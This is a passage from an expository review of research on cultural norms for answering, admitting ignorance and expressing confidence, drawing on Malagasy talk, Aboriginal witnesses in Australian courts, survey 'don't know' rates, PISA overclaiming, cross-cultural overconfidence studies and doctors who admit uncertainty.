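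Prince's theoretical argument is stronger than Keenan's, although she relies on Keenan's printed examples and has to assume what the Malagasy listener at the door believed. *Universal properties of interaction* takes a similar position to Prince's, holding that people cooperate in talk by default, despite plenty of counterexamples. Even if Prince is right about Grice, Keenan's observation matters for how listeners interpret answers, because the same vague reply suggests ignorance to one audience and secrecy to another. A user who tends to read vagueness as secrecy might take an assistant's "I don't know" as a refusal to share what it knows and press it for an answer, which would undo much of the benefit of building an assistant that abstains.

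It is uncertain how far the habit extends, even within Madagascar. Keenan's earlier paper, *Norm-makers, norm-breakers* (1974), described a small community on the southern central plateau where people were supposed to avoid confronting each other directly. Women often broke this norm and handled situations that called for directness, while men handled those where indirectness was desirable. An outsider who had spoken only to the men would have formed a much simpler picture of how Malagasy people talk.

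### Saying "yes" in Australian police interviews and courts

Lawyers and linguists in Australia have long worried about another kind of unreliable answer, *gratuitous concurrence*, in which a speaker says "yes" to a question whether or not they agree with it or even understand it. Diana Eades, a linguist whose work Australian courts have cited, says in *Judicial understandings of Aboriginality and language use* (2016) that observers have documented a strong tendency towards it among Aboriginal people in interviews since the mid-1800s. She is concerned because a suspect who agrees to whatever a police officer proposes can confess to something he did not do.

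Eades explains that such a "yes" often has little to do with the facts. It can mean that the speaker wants to seem obliging and hopes that things will work out between the two of them. A judge gave a slightly different explanation in *R v Anunga*, a 1976 case that led to guidelines for police interviews. He said that most Aboriginal people are courteous and give white questioners the answer they seem to want, but that even those who are not courteous react in the same way to an authority figure such as a policeman. His point about authority suggests that fear or deference may explain many of these answers, in which case the same person might readily disagree with a neighbour.

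Concurrence is also easier than inventing directions, because the witness only has to accept a proposition that the questioner supplies. Someone who often says "yes" to a policeman might therefore never make up an answer to an open question. *On Common Difficulties Facing Aboriginal Witnesses*, a 2007 submission to the Federal Court of Australia by the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Social Justice Commissioner, describes something closer to an answering norm. An Aboriginal witness who is asked how many drinks he had may answer with a comparison ("Must be more than Freddie"). But if he realises that the court wants a number, he may give a precise but wrong one, then a different one when asked again.

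"I don't know" is no easier to interpret. The Commissioner notes that Aboriginal people generally consider direct questions rude, and that a witness may say "I don't know" or "I don't remember" to show disapproval of the questioning. According to Eades, people in many Western societies take a pause of more than about a second in an interview to mean that the speaker has nothing to say or is making something up, whereas in much Aboriginal conversation silence is a productive part of the exchange. If the Garrwa average of 0.75 seconds is typical of such conversation, an ordinary pause could last more than a second.

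#### Who does it apply to?

Courts have disagreed about which Aboriginal people this description covers. In *R v Aubrey* (1995), a 16-year-old from Cherbourg, a large Aboriginal community in Queensland, appealed against his conviction for manslaughter. Police had interviewed him without a lawyer, although their own rules required one for "persons under disability". Under the rules, this category would include many Aboriginal people. The trial judge thought the rules were aimed mainly at tribal people living apart from European ways. Two of the three appeal judges reached the same result for different reasons, and the appeal failed. One of them noted that the teenager spoke English well and had given some long, descriptive answers. The third judge thought the trial judge's view was too narrow and would have excluded the confession.

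Eades sides with the dissenting judge on the language. She argues that a person can use grammar and vocabulary close to general Australian English and still have Aboriginal habits of conversation, which a court cannot easily detect from a transcript. She thinks these habits come from the people someone grew up with and talks to, and that living near a city does not remove them, nor do poverty or alcohol produce them. Her claim is plausible but hard to test in a particular case, because if a fluent witness says "yes" to a damaging question, the transcript alone cannot show whether he was being agreeable or telling the truth.

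Some of these answers may reflect misunderstanding instead. The Commissioner cites a land claim in which lawyers kept asking either-or questions such as "Did you go out or did you stay at home?" and the witnesses kept replying "Uwa" ("yes"). Answers to negative questions can also be misread, because in some varieties of Aboriginal English "no" in reply to "Didn't you see him?" means that the speaker did see him. Cooke, in *Indigenous interpreting issues for courts*, reports that some lawyers think an interpreter makes it harder to lead an Aboriginal witness. If they are right, at least part of the agreement comes from difficulty with English rather than from a norm of pleasing the questioner.

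Some judges have warned the jury. An article abstract in NSW Parliament's *Answers to questions on notice* (2014) recommends giving the warning before the witnesses are called. But a warning about a whole group can be unfair to individuals, or to the side that needs their evidence. In a case recorded in Queensland Judgments, the judge told the jury that Indigenous witnesses may agree with what a lawyer puts to them, and that it had to decide whether each agreement was deliberate and thoughtful. Many of the witnesses, including non-Indigenous ones, had become confused. One question on appeal was whether the warning had weakened the effect of the cross-examination.

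The Commissioner acknowledges that much of the literature is general and suggests asking members of the witness's own community what would help. Lawyers can also let witnesses tell their story in their own words and check a doubtful "yes" with a non-leading question. A researcher could go further by asking people whether they agree with a statement and, some time later, with its opposite. Someone who agrees both that he left before dark and that he left after dark is concurring, confused or worn down by the questioning. Finding out how much of this is cultural would require comparing Aboriginal and other witnesses in a language each understands well, with the same questioner and the same stakes.

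## Surveys and tests that let people say they do not know

Researchers can use a survey to ask thousands of people in many countries the same question and offer "don't know" as an ordinary choice, so that nobody has to volunteer it. Surveys are therefore a good way to test whether groups differ in their answering norms, but they provide little evidence about how people interpret other people's answers.

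### What a "don't know" rate measures

A "don't know" rate depends on both what people know and how willing they are to admit ignorance, as do the counts of answers in recorded talk. If the question has a right answer, the wrong answers help separate the two.

Suppose an interviewer asks people in countries A and B which of two treaties came first, and half the people in each country know. Of those who don't know, everyone in A guesses, but only one in five in B does.

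| | Correct | Wrong | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Country B | 55 | 5 | 40 |

A newspaper that printed only the correct answers would report that A is much better informed. But half of all blind guesses between two choices are right, so each wrong answer implies one lucky one:

people who know = correct − wrong

chance of answering when ignorant = (2 × wrong) / (2 × wrong + "don't know")

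This gives 50 people in each country who know the answer. The chance that someone who doesn't know will answer anyway is 1 in A and 0.2 in B. (With *m* choices, the number to subtract from the correct answers is wrong / (*m* − 1).) Financial literacy surveys ask people in many countries the same few questions about interest and inflation, and readers who compare only the share who answer correctly can make the same mistake.

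The calculation treats every wrong answer as a guess. But people who firmly believe something false also answer wrongly, so a country where a misconception is common would seem to have a strong norm of answering rather than admitting ignorance.

Sicinski (1970), in *'Don't Know' Answers in Cross-National Surveys*, found this sort of difference in a survey of Norway, France and Poland in 1964 and 1965. Norwegians were clearly more inclined to give a wrong answer than to admit ignorance, while French and Polish respondents tended to say "don't know". The pattern held for every question, so a single misconception is unlikely to be the cause. Sicinski concluded that Norwegians' scores were probably too high relative to the others, because some of them had guessed correctly.

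Theories of face give no reason to expect this result in Norway in particular, which shows the risk of guessing which societies have answering norms. The result might also reflect how the survey was run. An interviewer who replies to "I don't know" with "Just give me your best idea" will record fewer non-answers than one who moves on, and polling organisations in different countries may train their staff differently. *‘Don’t Know’ Responses to Survey Items on Trust in Police* (2017) lists interviewing errors, translation errors and cultural differences as possible reasons why non-answers are more common in one country's data.

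Pew Research Center reports that people are much less likely to skip a survey question online than when they speak to an interviewer. This is evidence against embarrassment in front of the interviewer being the main thing that stops people from admitting ignorance, since they should then skip more online, where nobody is watching. But the comparison is not a clean test of face, because someone on the phone can simply say "no idea", while someone online may not realise that they can press "Next page" without answering. A country surveyed online could therefore seem readier to answer than one surveyed face to face, even if their norms were identical.

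Questions of opinion have no right answer to check against. Sicinski suspected that the Norwegian habit affected these questions too, which would mean that some people were guessing at their own opinions. *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”* (2021) offers a partial check. Across 161 questions from 11 surveys, it finds that the share of people who say "don't know" to a question explains about half of the variation in how confident the others are in their answers. When many people decline a question, those who answer it tend to be less sure as well. "Don't know" rates are therefore informative about uncertainty, at least for comparing questions. They leave the other half of the variation unexplained, and comparisons between countries are also affected by any differences in people's willingness to admit that they are unsure.

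### Questions about things that do not exist

Researchers can avoid the problem of misconceptions by asking about something nobody can know. In 1972 Phillips and Clancy asked people how often they had used various new books, television programmes and films, none of which existed. Paulhus and colleagues turned the idea into a standard test in 2003. They gave people a list in which a fifth of the items were invented and the rest were real, and asked which they recognised. Claiming to know an invented item is called *overclaiming*.

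Consider two groups who each say they know 80% of the real items. Group X claims 10% of the invented items and group Y claims 40%. On the real items alone the groups look identical. If people claim a real item they don't know as readily as an invented one, then

share claimed = share known + (share not known × share of invented items claimed)

Solving this for the share known gives 78% for X (0.7 / 0.9) and 67% for Y (0.4 / 0.6), so Y knows less than X and hides its ignorance better.

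Many researchers make a simpler correction by subtracting the invented items from the real ones, which gives 70 for X and 40 for Y. This ranks the groups correctly but turns a gap of 11 points in knowledge into one of 30, because Y's score is lowered both by knowing less and by overclaiming. The result is a reasonable index of how well people tell real items from invented ones, but not an estimate of how much they know.

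Researchers also ask for opinions on invented items. In a study of Soviet political attitudes, Raymond Duch and James Gibson found that about 19% of their sample gave an opinion on a fictitious organisation, although the researchers had explicitly offered the option of having no opinion. That share seems to be higher than usual for Western surveys.

### The declarative fraction

The largest body of data on overclaiming comes from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), a test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the 2012 questionnaire, students rated their familiarity with 16 mathematical terms on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well, understand the concept". Thirteen of the terms were real, such as "cosine" and "polygon". The test's designers invented the other three, "proper number", "subjunctive scaling"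 and "declarative fraction", by joining a word from grammar to a word from mathematics.

*Bullshitters. Who Are They and What Do We Know about Their Lives?* (Jerrim, Parker and Shure, 2019) compares the answers of 40,550 students in nine countries, counting the four parts of the United Kingdom separately. It covers only English-speaking countries because an invented term may sound more plausible in translation. The scores below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individuals differ, and a higher score means more overclaiming. "Advantage gap" is the difference in score between the most and least advantaged quarters of students.

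| Country | Average score | Boys minus girls | Advantage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| United States | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Australia | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| New Zealand | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| England | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Ireland | −0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Northern Ireland | −0.27 | 0.35 | not calculated |
| Scotland | −0.43 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

Jerrim, Parker and Shure first left Wales out of the ranking because their statistical model fitted the Welsh data badly. In a revised version, *Overclaiming. An international investigation using PISA data* (2023), they built the scale with a different model and were able to include Wales, which fell in the middle group with England. The countries still formed three clusters, but the gaps shrank. Boys outscored girls by 0.2 to 0.3 in most countries, and the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students ranged from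 below 0.15 in England and Canada to almost 0.3 in New Zealand. North American students still outscored those in Ireland, Northern Ireland and Scotland by more than 0.4.

The difference between countries is therefore slightly larger than the difference between boys and girls. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.4 means that a randomly chosen Canadian would outscore a randomly chosen Scot about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Immigrants also overclaimed more than other students in most of the countries, though not in the United States, so countries could differ partly because some have more immigrant students.

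One of the invented terms, "proper number", is flawed because students may have confused it with "real number", a genuine concept. Good mathematicians were especially likely to say they had heard of "proper number". In Ireland, the top quarter of mathematics students scored 0.87 higher than the bottom quarter on the original scale. Once Jerrim and colleagues allowed for "proper number" working differently in the two groups, the gap fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. The advantage gap also fell by around 0.2 in Scotland, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, but did not disappear. Students in the middle of the scale often claimed to know "proper number" but neither of the other two invented terms, which looks more like misreading than boasting.

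#### Is it a norm or a mistake?

A student who ticks "know it well" beside "declarative fraction" may feel that she ought to know it, or she may sincerely think she does. Answers to the rest of the questionnaire suggest that many students are sincerely overconfident. Two-thirds of the students who overclaimed most were confident that they could work out a car's petrol consumption, compared with 40% of those who overclaimed least. A large gap in confidence between high and low overclaimers remained even among students of equal measured ability in the same school. Such overconfidence leads people to give wrong answers even when they aren't expected to answer.

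The setting also differs from a street corner, because the students were filling in a form, with nobody waiting for help and little face to lose. Petrocelli's experiments with about 500 participants, which Jerrim and colleagues describe, come closer to testing a norm of answering. He found that people were more likely to talk without regard for the truth when they felt obliged to give an opinion, whatever they knew about the subject, and less likely when they expected to have to justify it. That fits the idea that people weigh how bad it would be to admit ignorance against the chance of being found out.

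If a norm shapes overclaiming in the PISA data, students don't seem to pick it up from their particular school. In most of the nine countries, less than 4% of the variation in overclaiming was between schools, so classmates differed from each other almost as much as students across the country did. But a norm that every school in a country taught equally would not show up in that figure.

Pennycook and Rand found that people who overclaim also judge fake news to be more accurate. This is slight evidence against the prediction that people used to guessing will discount confident answers, since those who guess most are more credulous. But the finding is about differences between individuals, and someone can live among people who guess without guessing much themselves.

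### Beyond the English-speaking countries

Vonkova, Papajoanu and Stipek (2018), in *Enhancing the Cross-Cultural Comparability of Self-Reports Using the Overclaiming Technique*, extended the comparison to 64 societies. They scored students in each society on *accuracy*, how well they told real terms from invented ones, and *exaggeration*, how readily they claimed to know terms of either kind. South Korean and Finnish students were accurate and exaggerated little, while Indonesian and Albanian students were inaccurate and exaggerated a lot. Students in Turkey and Macao scored high on both measures, and those in Sweden and Luxembourg scored low on both.

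Across all 64 countries, only 1% of students recognised every real term and no invented one, while 19.5% claimed to know everything on the list, including the invented terms. Countries whose students claimed to know more real mathematics did not do better on the mathematics test (the correlation was −0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Subtracting claims to know the invented terms raised the correlation to 0.68. When a survey compares what people in different countries say they know, overclaiming is therefore likely to hide the real differences unless the survey includes a way to detect it.

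The exaggeration score counts claims about real terms, so students who have been taught more of them will score higher without inventing anything. It also depends on how plausible the invented terms sound in each language, a problem the English-only ranking avoids.

Researchers have tried to explain the ranking with measures of national culture. Fell and König (2018), in *Examining Cross-Cultural Differences in Academic Faking in 41 Nations*, used data on 233,428 students and found more overclaiming in countries that scored higher on in-group collectivism (loyalty to family and similar groups), humane orientation (how far a society encourages kindness and generosity) and gender egalitarianism. The link with humane orientation is consistent with people answering to be helpful. Collett and O'Shea's appeal to different values might suggest the same motive for the Iranians who gave directions.

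But Fell and other colleagues also found more overclaiming in countries where corruption and other rule-breaking are common, which suggests dishonesty. Both correlations can hold, but they are hard to reconcile as explanations of why students overclaim. Differences in wealth or teaching could also explain either one, and a link between kindness and overclaiming across countries does not show that kinder students overclaim more than others in the same country.

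### Courtesy and agreement

*Courtesy bias* is the tendency of respondents to give the answer they think will please the questioner. Jones drew attention to it in 1963 in surveys in South-East Asia. For example, a farmer who went back to his old well months ago may still praise an aid agency's new pump when a visitor from the agency asks about it, because she has come a long way. An answering norm affects whether people answer, whereas courtesy bias affects which answer they choose. The two can work together, as when the farmer tells the visitor he has heard of the agency's training programme although he has not.

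A label attached to a region does not show how strong the bias is there, or that it is weaker elsewhere. Researchers can measure the bias by randomly assigning who asks the questions. If farmers praise the pump 30 points more often to the agency's staff than to a stranger with no stake in it, courtesy or caution probably accounts for the difference, and researchers can run the same test in a second country. They can also let people reply in private, or word the question so that criticism is as easy as praise ("Some farmers use the pump and others prefer the well"). The same precautions apply when a technology company asks its users how much they trust its assistant.

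*Acquiescence* is agreeing with a statement regardless of its content. The yes-saying that worries Australian courts is an extreme and disputed case. In surveys, researchers usually deal with acquiescence by asking about both a statement and its opposite. Suppose 70% of people in country A agree that they check what strangers tell them, and 50% agree that they rarely bother. In country B, the figures are 60% and 40%. If researchers used only the first statement, they would conclude that people in A check more. But the difference between the two statements is 20 points in both countries, so A's higher figure on the first statement reflects a greater readiness to agree.

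People who agree equally with a statement can also choose different points on a rating scale. In one comparison, American students chose the ends of the scale more often and East Asian students the middle. *Investigating the differences in student reporting behavior across different world regions* (2021) reports that students in South American countries choose "strongly agree" over "agree" more often than students in North America. A common correction is the *anchoring vignette*, a short description of an invented person or situation that everyone rates. If students in two countries read about the same unruly classroom and one group rates its teacher more generously, researchers can lower that group's ratings of its own teachers to compensate. This assumes that students judge the invented teacher by the same standard as their own.

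These corrections can remove too much for a study of answering norms. Agreeing to please and choosing some answer over none are errors to a researcher who wants to know about pumps or mathematics, but they may be the habits that a researcher studying the norms wants to measure. Sicinski suggested comparing similar groups within populations, rather than whole populations, when response styles differ greatly.

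### Do the measures agree?

Within countries, groups that say "don't know" more often also tend to overclaim less. Pierre Bourdieu, a French sociologist, noticed that women and people with less education were more likely to say "I don't know" to political questions in French polls. In PISA, girls and less advantaged students claimed to know fewer invented terms, such as "declarative fractions". Women may have known less about the politics that pollsters chose to ask about, but no student could know more than another about terms that don't exist. The PISA result therefore makes it more likely that the difference in the polls was partly due to willingness to admit ignorance.

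The evidence is weaker for comparisons between countries. *Investigating the differences in student reporting behavior across different world regions* uses three kinds of measure from PISA 2012 for 63 countries and economies: the use of extreme answers, responses to vignettes, and overclaiming. In a preliminary analysis, students in countries with more exaggeration also tended to avoid the bottom of other scales, for instance by choosing "disagree" where others would choose "strongly disagree". The measures agree to that extent, but this casts some doubt on the overclaiming scores, because the bottom of the mathematics scale is "never heard of it". A student who avoids bottom categories will say he has heard of subjunctive scaling "once or twice" and look like a mild overclaimer. Counting only students who say they understand the concept would largely remove this problem.

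Jerrim and colleagues checked whether English-speaking students who overclaimed were answering carelessly or trying to look good. Overclaiming was almost unrelated to how hard students said they had tried on the test or how often they said they had missed school. This is good evidence that overclaimers were not ticking the highest box throughout. It is weaker evidence that they were not trying to look good, because they did give the more respectable answer elsewhere. 70% of them said they would study a map if they didn't know the way to the zoo, compared with 57% of the students who overclaimed least.

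These findings do not link how students answer in the classroom to how people answer strangers on the street. Iran did not take part in PISA 2012, so there is no Iranian overclaiming score to compare with England's for the study in which Iranians directed strangers to a place that did not exist. The Norwegians who guessed in the 1960s were adults asked about public affairs, and even a matching PISA score would come from teenagers asked about mathematics two generations later.

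## Laboratory studies of confidence and of advisers who admit doubt

Surveys that offer "don't know" let people decline to answer, but laboratory psychologists more often make everyone answer and then ask how sure they are. Their experiments provide little evidence about whether people feel obliged to answer, but they can show whether "I'm certain" means as much from one group of speakers as from another. Other researchers have studied how people judge an adviser, usually a doctor, who admits to being unsure.

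### The two-choice task

In the usual experiment, participants choose between two answers to a question, such as whether London or New York is farther north, and then give the probability that they are right. The scale runs from 50% to 100%, because anyone who thought an answer was less than 50% likely to be right would pick the other one. Choosing 50% means the participant is guessing, which is as close as the task comes to "I don't know".

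Researchers then calculate

bias = mean confidence − share of answers that are correct

*Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) cites a typical result from a 1977 study, in which participants were 72.4% sure on average but got only 63.8% of the answers right. The difference is a bias of 0.086, and a positive bias means overconfidence. The same study found that people are most overconfident on hard questions and sometimes underconfident on easy ones. Comparing two countries is therefore misleading if one group finds the questions harder.

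Lawrence Phillips, a psychologist running such experiments in the United States in the 1960s, noticed that students from Asia gave characteristically different judgments. He later tested this with George Wright in England, and in studies between 1977 and 1980 they found that South-East Asian participants were more overconfident than British ones. The samples included Malays, Indonesians, Malaysian Indians and Hong Kong Chinese. The difference appeared whether people answered in English or in their own language, and among managers and clerks as well as students.

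Wright and Phillips (1980), in *Cultural variation in probabilistic thinking*, report that the difference between people raised in Asian and British cultures outweighed any effect of religion, occupation or sex. They describe the Asian participants as using fewer gradations between knowing and not knowing. In *Cultural differences in probabilistic thinking*, Wright, Phillips and colleagues found that neither the number of probability expressions in Indonesian nor how well Malay participants could tell English probability words apart predicted the differences.

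Whitcomb, Önkal and colleagues, in *Probability judgment accuracy for general knowledge*, compared Americans and Turks, with confidence stated as percentages, pie diagrams and odds. The differences were similar to those between Western and Asian samples. Lau and Ranyard (2005), in *Chinese and English probabilistic thinking and risk taking in gambling*, tested 120 gamblers and non-gamblers. The Chinese participants thought less in terms of probability than the English ones and made riskier bets in an imaginary horse race.

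However, Yates and colleagues point out that some of the questions in the early comparisons may have been harder for the Asian participants than for the British, which alone could have made the Asian participants more overconfident.

### China, Japan and the United States

Yates and colleagues chose questions that they expected to be equally hard everywhere, such as whether potatoes grow better in cool or warm climates. They compared 62 people in Beijing, mostly psychology students, with 44 students at the University of Michigan, and then added 92 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. The figures below are group medians.

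| | China | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct | 69.0% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Bias | 0.134 | 0.072 | 0.084 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0.117 | 0.089 | 0.099 |
| Probability score (lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.212 | 0.209 |

The Chinese participants were clearly more overconfident, although they got at least as many answers right. They said they were 100% certain of 47.7% of their judgments, but about 83% of those were correct, so a listener who took them literally would have been misled about one time in six.

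They were also better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Their confidence was about 12 percentage points higher when they were right than when they were wrong, compared with 9 points for the Americans. Yates and colleagues call this skill *discrimination*. Listeners can correct for poor calibration more easily than for poor discrimination. If they know that a speaker who claims to be 100% sure is right about 83% of the time, they can adjust for that. But if the speaker sounds equally sure of everything, they can't use that confidence to judge which answers are more likely to be right.

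The *probability score* combines both qualities. For each answer it is

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Saying 90% costs 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A person who tossed a coin for every answer and always said 50% would score 0.25. The three groups' scores did not differ reliably, because the Chinese participants' better discrimination made up for their greater overconfidence. None of the groups did much better than the coin-tosser, and 29% of the Chinese participants, 36% of the Americans and 23% of the Japanese failed to beat it at all.

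The Japanese students resembled the Americans on every measure, with no statistically reliable difference in overall accuracy or any part of it. The students in Hokkaido used degrees of certainty much as those in Michigan did, which is hard to reconcile with Wright and Phillips's earlier suggestion that Westerners think in such degrees while Asians tend towards absolutes. Yates and colleagues suggest that economic circumstances may matter as much as cultural tradition, since technologically oriented societies might reward people for stating probabilities precisely.

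The sessions also differed in ways unrelated to nationality. The Americans were paid and worked through a booklet at their own pace. The Chinese participants read the questions from a projector in a single group session, as an exercise in a course on judgment, and a few of them were psychology faculty.

In a further experiment, 60 Chinese and 54 American students estimated quantities such as the area of Australia. For each one they gave a low and a high figure, meant to leave a 1% chance that the truth was below the range and a 1% chance that it was above. The ranges should therefore have missed the truth 2% of the time. For quantities that already existed, the Chinese students' ranges missed it 59.8% of the time and the Americans' 53.8%. For future quantities, such as the temperature a few days later, the rates were 53.2% and 41.4%. The Chinese students were again more overconfident, but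 the gap between the countries was small compared with both groups' error.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

A bias score can hide what sort of mistake people are making. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, distinguish three:

- *overestimation*, thinking that one performed better than one did
- *overplacement*, thinking that one ranks higher among other people than one does
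- *overprecision*, being surer of a belief than the evidence justifies

The three do not always occur together. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their performance yet believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both tendencies reverse. The two-choice task measures overestimation and overprecision together. A participant who averages 80% confidence over 29 questions is in effect predicting about 23 right answers, so a positive bias could mean too much confidence in each answer or too high an estimate of the total.

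In *Overconfidence Across Cultures*, Moore, Dev and Goncharova (2018) measured all three kinds. They compared participants from the United States and Britain with participants from India and China, then ran a second study with a new task in the United States and India. The Indian participants overestimated their performance more, but neither overplacement nor overprecision differed consistently between cultures. Difficulty affected overestimation and overplacement in the same way across cultures, which suggests that the measures worked similarly in each. Moore and colleagues conclude that earlier reports of greater overconfidence in collectivist cultures may be less robust than they seemed.

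The same three researchers had reported different results in *Cultural Differences in Overconfidence*, a May 2018 conference poster. The poster reported greater overprecision in collectivist cultures and no systematic difference in the other two kinds of overconfidence. The published paper is the better guide, but the change is a reason not to rely heavily on either result. Overprecision matters most for a study of confident answers because it concerns how far a listener can trust a speaker's certainty.

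In *Overconfidence is universal?* (2018), Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the task. Their participants were 66 Canadians of European descent, 63 Canadians of East Asian descent, 109 students in Hong Kong and 81 in Japan. Each took a mathematics test and an "empathy" test, in which they named the emotion in photographs of people's eyes. Before and after each test, they guessed how they ranked among other students by spreading ten tokens over ten bands, from the bottom tenth to the top tenth. Half the participants, chosen at random, used real coins and could keep those they placed in the correct band.

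The table shows how far people's predicted rank exceeded their actual rank, in percentile points, according to the researchers' statistical model. Negative numbers mean that people ranked themselves too low.

| | European Canadian | East Asian Canadian | Hong Kong | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, tokens, before the test | 10.5 | 11.1 | 6.3 | −2.5 |
| Empathy, coins, before the test | 13.7 | 10.9 | 10.1 | 8.9 |
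| Mathematics, coins, before the test | 6.0 | 6.6 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Mathematics, coins, after the test | −0.8 | −1.5 | 5.2 | 8.6 |

Japanese students appeared modest in the first condition but the most overconfident of the four groups in the last, so a researcher who ran only one of the two would have missed this difference.

Most of the 11-point change came from the Japanese students' actual rank, which was lower in the group that used coins. Their predicted rank was about 4 points higher in that group, a difference that could easily be chance. Each group had only about 40 Japanese students, so those who received coins may have been weaker at the tests.

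The study also measured how narrowly people spread their tokens. Hong Kong students spread them most widely, the opposite of what the researchers expected from earlier work on Chinese samples. But nobody knows how wide an accurate spread would have been, so the measure can rank the groups but can't show that any of them was overconfident. It also mixes confidence with attitudes to risk. Participants win the most money on average by putting every token on the most likely band, however unsure they are, while cautious participants will spread them to avoid leaving with nothing. Hong Kong students spread theirs even more widely when the tokens were real coins, which seems to be at least partly caution about money.

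### Why the groups might differ

More schooling might make people less overconfident. Egan (2024) found that less educated respondents and older respondents were more likely to be overconfident. Differences in education level could therefore distort comparisons between national samples. They cannot explain the result in Beijing, where the participants were students and staff of leading institutions and answered as many questions correctly as the Americans. What schools teach might still matter, for instance if pupils in one country practise estimating probabilities while pupils in another practise finding the single right answer.

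Another possibility is that the groups differed only in how they used the scale. Some people may write "100%" to mean "this is my answer", without feeling any surer than an American who writes "80%". A research project listed on Grantome, a database of research funding, aimed to test whether the differences between Western and Asian samples appeared only in the judgments people reported directly. Offering bets is one way to find out, because someone who really is 100% sure should be willing to stake ten dollars to win one.

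Two results from Beijing count against this explanation. The Chinese students were also more overconfident when they estimated quantities, a task with no percentage scale to mark. And they did better than the Americans on a measure of discrimination, which depends only on how well people's confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones. A habit of writing higher numbers would not produce that better score. The response habits found in survey research would not obviously predict the Chinese students' overconfidence either, since East Asian students in one comparison preferred the middle of rating scales.

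Another test is to reward accuracy, since people should drop a mere habit of reporting when it loses them a reward. *Why do young children overestimate their task performance?* describes an experiment in which 89 Chinese and 104 Dutch children aged four and five predicted how well they would do at a physical task and a memory task. A promised reward for accurate predictions reduced the Chinese children's overestimates of their physical performance but not the Dutch children's. Neither group overestimated its memory. The Chinese children could therefore avoid at least some of their overestimation. Muthukrishna and colleagues, by contrast, found that students did not rank themselves more accurately when money was at stake.

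An answering norm could also raise confidence if people who feel they ought to have an answer also feel they ought to sound sure of it. Cheng, Anderson and colleagues (2020) examined whether people pick up overconfidence from those around them, which is one way a group could come to treat a certain level of confidence as normal. But the two-choice task is a poor test of an answering norm because everyone has to answer every question.

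How often people chose 50%, the bottom of the confidence scale, is the best clue to whether they were reluctant to admit ignorance. In Yates and colleagues' study, 9.6% of the Chinese participants' judgments were wrong answers given with 50% confidence. If half of such guesses are right, these participants chose 50% in about 19% of their judgments. They also claimed certainty in nearly half. People reluctant to admit ignorance would have avoided 50%, so this pattern fits Wright and Phillips's description of fewer gradations between knowing and not knowing better than it fits a norm against admitting ignorance. But the students were marking a form, and might have behaved differently in front of a stranger who needed help.

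Whatever the explanation for these results, Yates and colleagues argue that miscommunication about uncertainty between people from different countries is virtually guaranteed, and that giving probabilities as numbers might even make it worse. A number looks exact, so a listener has less reason to ask what the speaker means by it.

### Reading phrases of doubt in two languages

Most people express doubt in words, and how readers in different countries interpret those words matters in accounting because international standards use terms such as "probable" and "virtually certain" to specify what companies should report. Doupnik and Richter, in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, asked accountants to assign a percentage to each of 16 such terms. American accountants read the terms in English, 109 German-speaking accountants read an official German translation, and 62 German-speaking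 accountants read the English terms.

The third group makes it possible to separate two causes. If German speakers and Americans read the same English phrase differently, Doupnik and Richter call this a *culture effect*. If German speakers read a phrase differently in English and in German, it is a *translation effect*. For "virtually certain" the two cancelled out:

| Who read it | Phrase | Mean probability |
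|---|---|---|
| American accountants | virtually certain | 91.75% |
| German-speaking accountants | virtually certain | 86.24% |
| German-speaking accountants | *so gut wie sicher* | 91.87% |

A comparison of Americans reading English with Germans reading German would have shown perfect agreement here, but a German accountant reading the English text would have interpreted it as less certain than an American would.

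The gap of five or six points may reflect reading in a second language more than culture. Someone unsure how strong an English phrase is will tend to give a less extreme figure. The German speakers also allowed a wider range of probabilities for "virtually certain" than the Americans, but Doupnik and Richter found no such difference when German speakers read the phrase in German.

That explanation is incomplete. Americans and German speakers disagreed on "expected", "not probable" and "no longer probable" even when each group read its own language, and translation was not the cause. Doupnik and Richter conclude that culture had a more pervasive effect than translation. They also found that the translator's choice mattered, since only one of three German versions of "no longer probable", *voraussichtlich nicht mehr*, conveyed the same level of probability as the English.

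German, Swiss and Austrian accountants interpreted the German terms almost identically, so nationality alone does not seem to change how people interpret them. But all of these accountants were trained and see the terms at work. People without that training might disagree more, both within and between countries.

Even a perfect translation leaves out part of what a phrase conveys. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviews research on three ways of expressing doubt: a phrase ("rain is likely"), a percentage ("70% chance of rain") and a range ("1–4 mm of rain"). Listeners learn from all three how strongly the speaker expects the outcome, but also something about the context of the conversation. A forecaster who says "1–4 mm", for instance, implies that it will rain and that she has some basis for an estimate.

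### Patients and doctors

Several research teams have studied how patients react when doctors give advice while admitting that they do not know what is wrong. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, people watched videos of a doctor who expressed either a lot of uncertainty about a diagnosis or a little. Some thought the doctor who expressed more uncertainty was more honest and trustworthy, and one liked words such as "likely" and "unlikely" for this reason. A few thought the doubt showed a lack of confidence, including one who was put off when the doctor mentioned a further test the patient could come back for.

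Some viewers thought that hearing about the uncertainty would make patients more likely to return if they got worse. Others felt able to return after watching the more confident doctor. Whether patients return matters more than whether they like the doctor, because a patient who trusts a wrong diagnosis too much may stay at home when he needs treatment.

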